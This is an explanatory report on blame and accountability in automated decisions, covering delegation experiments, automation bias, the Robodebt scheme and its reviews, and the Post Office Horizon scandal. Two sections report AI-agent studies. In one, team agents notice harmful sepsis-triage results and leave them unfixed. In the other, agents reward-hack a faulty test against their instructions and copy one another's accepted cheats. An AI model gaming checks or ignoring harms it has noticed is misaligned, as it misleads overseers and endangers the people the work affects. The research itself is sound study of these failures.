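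In the machine group, people who failed after using their own answers received an average bonus of €0.85, while those who failed after delegating to the algorithm received €1.30. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.041, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if there were no real effect). In the human group, the average bonuses were €0.73 and €0.83, and the difference was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

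Their evidence for this is weak. The conclusion requires the benefit of delegating to be larger in the machine group than in the human group, and they report no test of that. A rough calculation from their averages and p-values gives a p-value of about 0.2 for that comparison, so chance could easily explain the difference. The average decider received a bonus even after failing, so delegating to a machine earned people a larger reward, whereas the title suggests that it spared them a punishment. Participants did not seem to expect any advantage from using a machine, since 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, which is not a significant difference.

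An earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl suggests the opposite. According to Kirchkamp and Strobel's review of it, only about 27% of participants delegated a decision affecting someone else to a computer when they could choose a person instead. Impartial observers gave larger rewards to those who chose a person, whatever the outcome. No single experiment has tested both results, but both could be true if people disapprove of using a machine for a decision that affects others and are more forgiving when it fails at a visual puzzle.

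The Jena experiment measured how responsible people felt, while Feier and colleagues measured how others treated them, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. A manager might feel fully responsible for a program's mistake and still escape punishment for it.

Other studies ask observers to divide blame between a person and a machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described fatal crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car. In some crashes, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. Observers placed most of the blame on whichever driver had made the mistake, human or machine. In other crashes, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both had made a mistake. In experiments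 with 786 and 382 people, observers of these crashes rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine for blame and causal responsibility on a 100-point scale.

The gap arose because people blamed the machine less when a human was also involved. A machine that was the main driver received 57 points if its backup was human and 68 if its backup was another machine, although it behaved the same way in both cases. The result gives some support to Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, but her examples concern operators with little real control, and these imaginary drivers could have prevented the crash. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since three more studies by Awad and colleagues, with different scenarios or questions, found gaps of about 4, 11 and 3 points. The 3-point gap came from the largest study, which had 2,000 participants.

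*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people saw even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, while still regarding the assistants as tools. People gave assistants that played an active part more credit for successes than blame for failures.

### Accountability and automation bias

In a 1999 study of automation bias, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do simplified flight tasks on a computer. Students with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at monitoring than students with only the ordinary instruments. Those with the aid missed problems it failed to report and followed its wrong instructions when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

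In a 2000 study by the same researchers, students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of both kinds of error. Accountability for narrower parts of the job, such as speed of response, did not reduce errors in this way. If managers judge Joan's case officer mainly on how many recommendations she clears, making her more accountable could leave her automation bias unchanged or make it worse.

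Whether this works for professionals is less clear. In a 1998 flight-simulator study, Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on experienced pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers had not induced that feeling, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to have it.

Skitka and colleagues also compared pairs of students with students working alone, and the pairs were just as likely to miss problems and follow wrong instructions. This is probably the closest evidence on the three checks that failed Alan Reed, and it suggests that a second person who looks at the same screen and trusts the same program adds little protection. It does not show that either person tried less hard because of the other, since both may have been misled in the same way.

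### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

Researchers can give AI agents the same job many times and change only how the work is organised. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same version of Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. They tested five versions of Claude, usually with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

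One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test group of 100, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents therefore had to decide how to trade safety against cost.

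With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On the second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation while attracting views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one job are therefore a poor guide to how a team of its agents will do on another.

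The researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts to find out whether diffusion of responsibility explained the gap. The model recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. It had to support each finding with an exact quotation. In the sepsis task, teams generally did these things less often than single agents. Some agents noticed a problem but left it to another agent, argued that it didn't matter, or carried on without comment.

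Srinivasan and colleagues then estimated how much of the gap remained after adjusting for these three behaviours. In the sepsis task, the behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's average advantage, which fell from 24 percentage points to 4. In the recommender task, the advantage fell only from 12 points to 10, and the reduction was not significant.

These percentages don't measure how much of the difference in safety was due to diffusion of responsibility. The researchers randomly assigned the arrangements, so differences in safety between a team and a single agent are effects of the arrangement. But they did not assign testing or fixing, so the share attributed to those behaviours is not causal, as they acknowledge. The model that read the transcripts also had information about how each run ended, which could have influenced its findings.

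Their use of the term also covers more than Darley and Latané's did. All the bystanders in 1968 heard the same emergency, but many of the coders had a narrow assignment and never ran the whole program, so they could not have seen its failures and ignored them. That is partly an effect of dividing up the work, and an organisation could fix it by requiring someone to test the whole system.

The researchers found better evidence of diffusion when they varied who was responsible for safety. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and should fix any problem it found, did not reliably help. It was more effective to have the manager name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis task, this raised the safety score by an average of 26 points, enough to close the gap, although it worked less well with two of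 the models.

Naming a lead raised the score in the recommender task by less than 2 points, which was not enough to close the 12-point gap. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a written safety specification that the manager shared with everyone. This added 32 points in the sepsis task and about 9 in the recommender task. The specification seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious, since they did not test more. Reviewing one another's code and talking in a group chat did not reliably help. The researchers also gave the single agent extra safety instructions, to check that the successful teams weren't benefiting merely from a reminder.

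The safety lead's role resembles the one Thompson proposed, in which a named person monitors an organisation's structure. These results support the idea, provided the person can see the whole system and has the power to change it. Because all the teams ran on Claude models, it is unclear how far the results apply to other models.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also behave worse in a group because they copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) examines reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test.

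In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model, Vaid varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. These agents saw whatever their teammates had done, which Vaid did not control. In a later experiment with planted records, a single accepted cheat raised the same model's cheating rate from 44% to 96%, a large effect but much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

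Several of the experiments separated copying from other explanations:

- **Team size.** Vaid put agents in teams of 7 or 256 with an empty record. None of 155 agents cheated in the small teams, and 2 of 159 cheated in the large ones.
- **Instructions.** A third of team members cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When it was removed from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.
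- **Approval.** Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

The label experiments show that approval matters, but agents also seem to copy a cheat because they learn a working method from it. Most agents copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer judged the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated. Catching a bad practice in a human organisation may also fail to stop it if everyone can still see that it works.

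Warnings worked less well when they came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted. After an honest teammate warned them about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when it had already marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. Three rounds after the first exposure, cheating had reached 30% in networks where honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they posted warnings.

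Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record). This difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

Team size alone had almost no effect in Vaid's study, but this doesn't contradict the findings of Srinivasan and colleagues, because each of Vaid's agents had its own complete copy of the task and couldn't leave part of it to another. The two studies also suggest that a model can have one problem without the other. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model that Vaid tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. The large gaps in the sepsis task came from earlier Claude models.

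### From the laboratory to an organisation

Participants in the die experiments could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, and nobody was going to lose their income. The task is still meaningful despite the low stakes. Köbis and colleagues cite research showing that people who cheat at it are also more likely to dodge fares and use deceptive sales practices. But knowing which people tend to cheat isn't enough to estimate how often the managers of a benefits agency would choose a harmful target.

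Most participants in these experiments were also strangers who met once, whereas agency staff have careers, friendships and supervisors, and learn from experience. Feier and colleagues' participants did not use the algorithm to escape punishment, but managers who had seen that tactic work might. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may also leave more evidence than speaking privately to a colleague. This could discourage people from giving dishonest instructions if a forum can obtain the records.

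Experiments with AI agents are closer to real use in one respect, because a company can deploy the same model with the same instructions. But Srinivasan and colleagues chose goals that no program could meet at the same time, and Vaid gave every agent a faulty test. These experiments show what can happen under pressure, but not how often companies create such conditions.

An agency could measure its own risk more directly by adding copies of old files with known false matches to officers' normal work and deciding at random whether an officer is the only checker or one of three. It could then compare how many false matches each officer catches, to see whether the extra checks make individuals less careful, and how many get past everyone, to see whether claimants are safer. Since the files would be copies, nobody's payments would stop if the officers missed a false match.

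## The Australian Robodebt scheme and the successive reviews of it

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated process, later nicknamed Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. Many of them owed nothing. Government lawyers, an ombudsman, consultants, tribunals, judges, a royal commission, disciplinary bodies and an anti-corruption commission each examined some part of the scheme. The later reviewers had hindsight and their predecessors' documents, which limits how fairly they can be compared with the earlier ones. But they all looked at the same scheme, and there are good records of what most of them saw and did.

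### How averaging created a debt

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earned each fortnight. The tax office's records were often less detailed, because an employer could report one total for a period as long as a financial year. Robodebt spread that total evenly across the fortnights in that period.

Suppose Nadia Cole earns $26,000 between July and December, at $2,000 a fortnight, and claims no benefits. Her job ends, and from January to June she earns nothing and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. She reports her income correctly throughout. Her employer's return gives her total pay for the financial year but not the months she worked. To simplify the real rules, suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in a fortnight. The calculation then goes like this:

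1. $26,000 divided by 26 fortnights is $1,000 a fortnight.
2. Nadia reported no income in her 13 fortnights on benefits, so the system infers that she failed to report $1,000 in each.
3. Someone earning $1,000 would lose half of the $900 above the threshold, which is $450, and would be entitled to only $50.
4. Nadia received $500, so the system records an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in all.
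5. A 10% penalty brings the debt to $6,435.

Nadia's true debt is zero. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same amount every fortnight of the period. An expert witness to the royal commission pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to be wrongly assessed, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The system asked people to explain a discrepancy before it raised a debt, but this gave them limited protection. According to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), letters went to addresses that could be years out of date, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. If Nadia had logged on and correctly confirmed that she earned $26,000 that year, the system could still have averaged the figure and raised the debt. To disprove the debt, she might have needed payslips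 from five years earlier. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months.

Officials had used averaging for more than 30 years, but normally as a last resort. Compliance officers handled about 20,000 cases a year, and before averaging they would check the file, contact the person and ask employers for details. For Robodebt, Human Services identified 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years and planned to deal with most of them online, with little or no staff involvement. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

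The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion. According to the Royal Commission, running and unwinding the scheme cost A$971 million in total and about A$565 million net, figures that government minister Bill Shorten read out in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*. By these figures, the scheme brought in only about A$406 million to offset its costs.

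These totals leave out most of the harm. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, told reporters that the government took $11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. After that, she could not afford medical care for her daughter. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), which carried her account, also links the scheme to suicides.

### Who relied on whose word

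The Department of Human Services made welfare payments, recovered debts and devised the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and legislation. The first four rows of the table follow the account in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), by the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), and the rest follow the Royal Commission's account.

| Participant | Part in the scheme | Relied on |
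| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance branch of Human Services | Designed it | Its own reading of the law, and the expectation that reviews and appeals would correct wrong debts |
| Social Services officials | Checked it against policy and law | Assurances from Human Services that it would not use averaging |
| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Took it to a Cabinet committee | The departments' sign-off that it needed no new legislation, and a finance department briefing |
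| Cabinet committee | Approved it | The submission that Morrison presented |
| Computer system | Calculated the debts | Employers' figures from the tax office |
| Compliance staff | Handled queries and directed people back to the website | The tax office data, which the scheme treated as correct until someone disproved it |
| Debt collectors | Pursued people who did not respond | The debts that Human Services had recorded |

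The crucial advice on whether the scheme needed new legislation changed within a few weeks. In February 2015 officials told Morrison in a formal briefing that the scheme would need a change in the law. He signed the briefing on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should work on that change. By 3 March the departments had a draft Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. The committee approved the final version on 25 March.

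The reviews disagree about whether anyone honestly believed the new wording. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that people closely involved could have thought the proposal no longer relied on averaging or no longer needed legislation. The NACC later concluded that some of them could have. In its account, Human Services staff gave Social Services false assurances, and the manager who gave them may himself have come to believe that the law already allowed averaging.

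This resembles diffusion of responsibility, since each participant expected that someone else had checked the law or would catch the mistakes. The records can't show whether any of them would have been more careful alone, which is what the experiments measured. Some had also been deceived, and trusting a colleague's lie doesn't necessarily mean taking less care.

### The first warnings, in 2014

The first reviewers were in-house lawyers at Social Services. Officials consulted them in late 2014 but were not obliged to follow their advice. The lawyers saw an early version of the proposal and identified its central flaw, which was that averaging might not be consistent with the law's requirement to use actual fortnightly income. Officials also received separate policy advice that debts calculated this way could be wrong.

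The lawyers missed little that mattered. Their advice failed because officials could leave it out of the Cabinet submission.

Human Services also consulted its own lawyers, one of whom raised concerns in July 2014 about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters refer to a possible debt without stating an amount. Jason Ryman, a manager who helped to devise the scheme, wrote that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". In November a colleague circulated a trial calculation for the 2010–11 financial year in which averaging produced an overpayment in 94% of cases. Staff could have compared a sample of those results with payslips before going further.

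The NACC blamed the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly, a rushed timetable, and pressure from a senior manager to deliver. It concluded that with competent independent legal advice, the scheme would very likely have gone ahead only with new legislation, or not at all.

### The misled Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating the scheme on his own initiative in January 2017, after weeks of news reports about false debts. He was independent of both departments and could ask for their documents, but he could not order them to stop the scheme.

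In February the Ombudsman asked Social Services for any legal advice it had on averaging. The department sent only a new opinion, which one of its lawyers had written after the investigation began. The lawyer advised that Human Services could use averaging as a last resort when someone had not provided income details, but cited no legislation or case to support this. The Royal Commission found that the lawyer had written the opinion under pressure. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, Social Services sent the 2014 opinion on 1 March, with an explanation of why it no longer applied.

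The NACC found three misleading claims in that explanation: that Human Services had changed how it would use averaging, that the change had removed the need for legislation, and that the 2014 opinion concerned a different proposal. The supposed change was that people could now correct the tax office's figures, but the original plan also allowed this. The instructions given to the lawyers in 2014 would have shown that the third claim was misleading, but Social Services did not send them.

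Deception explains only part of the Ombudsman's failure. By March he had an opinion from the government's own lawyers that cast doubt on averaging, and a newer one that cited no legal authority. The Royal Commission considered the explanation given for the difference between them both untrue and nonsensical. Even so, he decided not to question in his report whether averaging was lawful. The report came out in April, after considerable input from Human Services staff. It criticised many technical faults but concluded that the system raised accurate debts from the available information and that its rules reflected the law.

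For the next two years, ministers and officials answered critics by citing the Ombudsman's report as proof that Robodebt was legal, although his view of the law had come largely from the departments themselves. He raised the legal question again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded him to leave it out of a follow-up report in 2019.

### Consultants and tribunals

In early 2017 Human Services also hired the consulting firm PwC to examine operational problems and plan improvements. As a contractor, PwC could not compel evidence, and it was not asked to assess whether the scheme was legal. Its staff had largely finished a critical report by June. The department never took delivery of the report but paid the rest of the fee.

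The Royal Commission alleged that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, told a PwC employee not to hand over the report, to keep the Ombudsman from learning that the scheme was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission demanded PwC's records of any such instruction, but none of the eight documents it received mentioned one. It concluded that Campbell had not acted corruptly. Whoever decided to withhold the report, the arrangement allowed a client to pay for a review without ever formally receiving the results.

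Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal addressed the law and set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. They had found the same flaw as the lawyers in 2014, but each decision applied to only one person.

Human Services complied with tribunal decisions by collecting other evidence in those individual cases, but it kept averaging everyone else's income. It disagreed with the decisions, so under its own arrangements it should have referred them to Social Services, which could have considered appealing to a higher level of the tribunal. An appeal might have produced a ruling that was harder to ignore. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn of them. Many people never appealed, partly because the debt notices did not explain the calculation,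 so the overturn rate among those who did would not have shown how many debts were false.

In mid-2018 Human Services finally sent Social Services a tribunal decision that averaging was unlawful. Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice, and in August the firm sent draft advice that agreed with the tribunal. Social Services did not have the draft finalised and did not act on it.

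### The 2019 court cases

Two people then challenged their debts in the Federal Court, which could make binding rulings on the law. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised Human Services in March 2019 that averaging had no basis in legislation. The department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping the case would end, instead of defending the practice and risking a loss. On its lawyers' suggestion, it also consulted the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who confirmed in September that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt.

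The government formally settled the second case, *Amato*, in November 2019, and the court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Just before the settlement, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone.

By this time in-house lawyers, tribunal members and a private law firm had all identified the problem. The in-house lawyers, who were the first to do so, worked for a department involved in the scheme, whereas the independent Ombudsman had accepted the department's explanation. Independence alone therefore doesn't explain who got the law right. The court cases succeeded where the earlier warnings had failed mainly because the departments could not treat a Federal Court ruling as applying to only one person.

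The court did not determine who was responsible. *Amato* ended in a settlement, and a class action for everyone affected settled in November 2020, on the day its trial was due to begin. In a 2021 ruling on the class action, Justice Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" and said that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful. Because there was no trial, nobody had questioned them about it in court.

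### The Royal Commission

A new government created the Royal Commission in August 2022, three months after winning power from the coalition that had introduced Robodebt. A royal commission is a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was a former chief justice of Queensland.

According to its own account, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 380 notices demanding information or documents and received more than 958,000 documents from the government. It heard 115 witnesses in hearings that anyone could watch online.

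With this access she reconstructed what officials had told one another, which no earlier reviewer had done. She learned of the warning missing from the Cabinet submission, the pressure on the lawyer in 2017 and the unused drafts from PwC and Clayton Utz. In July 2023 she reported that there had been "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She also criticised the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other oversight bodies for doing nothing effective to stop it.

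The Royal Commission's main limitation was that it began almost three years after the government had stopped relying on averaging alone, so it could explain the harm but not prevent it. Holmes put her allegations against individuals in a sealed chapter to avoid prejudicing later cases. The public did not learn whom she had referred to the NACC until March 2026.

### Disciplinary inquiries and the NACC's refusal

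Holmes also sent information to the Australian Public Service Commission, which investigates breaches of the public service's code of conduct. *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*, an article on the technology news site *Information Age*, puts the number of people referred at 16. In September 2024 the Public Service Commission announced that 12 of them had breached the code. Such inquiries can lead to penalties for current employees, but many people involved in Robodebt had retired or moved on. Holmes wanted Parliament to allow formal disciplinary declarations against former staff and former agency heads.

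The most serious allegations went to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), a new body that investigates corruption in the federal public sector. By April 2024, a deputy commissioner acting for NACC Commissioner Paul Brereton had decided to take no action on any of the six people Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes had referred.

Members of the public complained about the refusal to the Inspector, who oversees the NACC. Brereton had declared a conflict of interest involving one of the six. The Inspector found that he had managed it wrongly because of a mistake of law or fact, and that this amounted to "officer misconduct" under the NACC's legislation. On the Inspector's recommendation, Brereton handed the decision to Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, who decided in February 2025 that the NACC should investigate all six.

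Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour led the new investigation. She had played no part in the original decision and had never met any of the six. Brereton took no part in the investigation and did not review drafts, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026). Nettle stayed on as chief adviser, so the person who had decided the allegations should be investigated also helped to judge them. The investigation cleared four of the six, so there is little sign that Nettle's dual role biased the outcome against them.

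### The findings of March 2026

Like the Royal Commission, the NACC could compel testimony and documents, and it had most of the Royal Commission's evidence. It held 35 days of private hearings with the six and 33 other witnesses. Its legislation allows public hearings only in exceptional circumstances, and Kilgour also feared that they could prejudice a prosecution or unfairly damage reputations. She had to decide whether the conduct of each of the six in certain events of 2015, 2017 and 2018 was corrupt, a narrower question than Holmes had.

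| Person | What the Royal Commission alleged | What the NACC found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services | Knew that the Cabinet submission left out averaging and the legal problem, and did nothing to correct it | Serious corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading Social Services officials about averaging in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman or attempting to |
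| Catherine Halbert, a group manager at Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel of Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Was knowingly involved in misleading Cabinet, and hid the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
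| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services and later prime minister | Allowed Cabinet to be misled, knowingly or by dishonestly failing to ask an obvious question | No corrupt conduct |

The finding against Withnell was also narrower than the allegation. Kilgour concluded that Withnell always knew averaging would be central to the scheme and told two Social Services officials otherwise. But she was not satisfied that he meant to mislead the Cabinet committee, because he may have been persuaded by then that the scheme needed no legislation.

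The two commissions disagree most clearly about Morrison. Holmes relied on the minute Morrison had signed, which said the scheme would require a change in the law. Five weeks later he presented a proposal that said the opposite, and he had done nothing to ensure the departments followed up the legal problem. Kilgour replied that the proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio that year, in a budget process that took ministers six weeks. She thought a minister working at that pace would rely on the departments' sign-off and was unlikely to have noticed the inconsistency. She also accepted his evidence that he had never said he wanted to avoid legislation, and the officials she questioned supported that evidence.

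Another of her arguments is weaker. She reasoned that if Morrison had suspected the proposal was misleading, he would have spoken up, because he would have foreseen that the deception was likely to come out soon and damage him politically. But ministers sometimes take such risks, and the omission stayed hidden for years, though Morrison could not have known in 2015 that it would.

In his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison welcomed the result as a rejection of the Royal Commission's key findings about him. He also said it supported his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. Holmes had called part of that evidence untrue. The NACC confirmed that the practice was more than 30 years old, but described the earlier version as a last resort after a full investigation. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly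 disappointing’* quotes Morrison as saying that ministers must be able to rely on departmental advice.

Kilgour stressed that someone cleared of corruption had not necessarily done the job well. She agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms and called the failures serious maladministration, which often falls outside the legal definition of corrupt conduct. An inquiry limited to whether individuals were corrupt can therefore leave much of the harm unexplained, even when the reviewer has strong powers.

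### Why nobody faced prosecution

The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, although it considered their conduct serious enough to refer. The NACC only had to be reasonably satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the conduct had occurred to make its own findings. A criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt and could not use the most important evidence.

Witnesses at a National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) hearing can't refuse to answer on the ground that the answer might incriminate them. In exchange, the law generally prevents prosecutors from using those answers against them in a criminal trial. The no-blame rules for accident investigations also restrict some uses of evidence to help investigators learn what happened.

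According to the NACC, prosecutors could have used what Withnell and Wilson had told the Royal Commission, but it was not enough. Withnell admitted to the NACC, but not to the Royal Commission, that he had written the changes that made it look as if the scheme would not use averaging, and that he had always known it would. Without those admissions, a jury could reasonably doubt how far he was involved and what he knew.

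Wilson told the NACC that she had probably left the 2014 opinion out of the first reply to the Ombudsman. She also described conversations in 2015 and 2016 in which a colleague asked whether the department should warn the minister that legislation might be necessary. Without this evidence, a jury could not rule out that someone else had removed the opinion or that she had believed what the department told the Ombudsman.

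The other evidence was too weak for a conviction, so the power to compel answers did not destroy an existing case. It allowed the NACC to establish facts that prosecutors probably couldn't have proved. For people who had lost money, this was a limited kind of accountability. De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". In March 2026 the Attorney-General told Parliament that every investigation arising from the Royal Commission had finished.

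### Which reforms took effect

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists 57 recommendations. In *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek say the government has accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. The government's count probably leaves out a final, unnumbered recommendation to repeal a rule that keeps Cabinet documents confidential.

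Two groups of recommendations address the deceptions directly, and the NACC reported both as implemented by February 2026:

- **Cabinet proposals.** Officials must state whether a budget proposal needs a change in the law to be lawful, and must attach any legal advice on that question.
- **The Ombudsman.** Heads of departments have a legal duty to make sure that their staff do their best to assist his investigations, and he has an additional power to obtain information.

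The NACC made no recommendations of its own because it considered these measures sufficient. It relied on the Prime Minister's department for their status and did not report any check of how well they worked. The measures also fall short of the safeguard Kilgour thought most effective, an independent legal opinion attached to every proposal of this kind. The Royal Commission's wording requires officials to attach existing legal advice and say whether the government's central legal office agrees with it, but doesn't require them to seek advice. The rule would have brought the 2014 opinion before Cabinet, but it might not catch a scheme whose designers never consulted a lawyer.

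Two other recommendations deal specifically with automated decisions. In the first, Holmes asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Where agencies automate decisions, she wanted people to have a clear way to seek review, websites to explain the process in plain language, and independent experts to have access to the rules and algorithms. In the second, she asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias.

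The government accepted the general framework and the auditing body, but its acceptance did not bring either into force. The February 2026 update did not cover them, and there is no confirmation that either was in operation by late 2026.

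## The Post Office Horizon and Dutch childcare benefits inquiries

In Australia, a court ruling helped force the government to give up income averaging. In the British and Dutch scandals, the courts themselves were wrong for years. British courts convicted hundreds of people because Horizon, an accounting program, showed money missing from their Post Office branches. Dutch judges upheld demands that parents with small gaps in their paperwork repay a whole year's childcare benefit. The courts in both countries had trusted someone else's judgment, so their rulings were not an independent check.

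### How Horizon turned errors into debts

Subpostmasters, most of them self-employed, run the majority of Britain's post offices. From 1999 the Post Office had them use Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash and calculated how much money each branch should hold. If the subpostmaster counted less than that, the branch had a shortfall.

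A software fault in Horizon could show a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015 a worker at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland tried to record the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, she pressed Enter several times, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000. The branch therefore appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu later found the same fault at dozens of other branches. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, though the Post Office denied this for years.

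The subpostmasters' contract made them liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. In practice, the Post Office demanded payment for almost any shortfall they couldn't explain. Subpostmasters also had to accept Horizon's accounts before they could continue trading. Anyone who kept the branch open by signing off a figure they knew was wrong risked a charge of false accounting.

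Jo Hamilton ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire. When Horizon showed a shortfall of about £2,000, she followed the helpline's instructions and the shortfall doubled. Her supposed debt eventually reached £36,000. The Post Office charged her with theft, although its own investigator had reported finding no evidence of it. The Post Office dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting.

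English law allows organisations to bring private prosecutions, so the Post Office could prosecute subpostmasters without the police or the public prosecutor. It was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor in the same case.

Auditors compared the cash in the branch with Horizon's figure and reported the difference as a loss. Investigators accepted that finding and asked where the money had gone, and the Post Office's lawyers relied on Fujitsu's assurances that the system was sound. None of them first established that any money was missing. Many subpostmasters also deferred to Horizon, assuming they had made a mistake they couldn't find, and the helpline told some of them that nobody else had the problem. The subpostmasters fit Elish's description of a moral crumple zone because they were closest to the system and had little control over it.

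### The presumption that a computer was working

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer-produced document in the English courts to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

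The Post Office had supported the change. Its criminal lawyers told the Law Commission that the old rule was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*.

According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned, and the side relying on the software must then prove that it was working. But subpostmasters saw only their own screens, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the fault records. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* points out that the Post Office knew of bugs that no subpostmaster could have noticed and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

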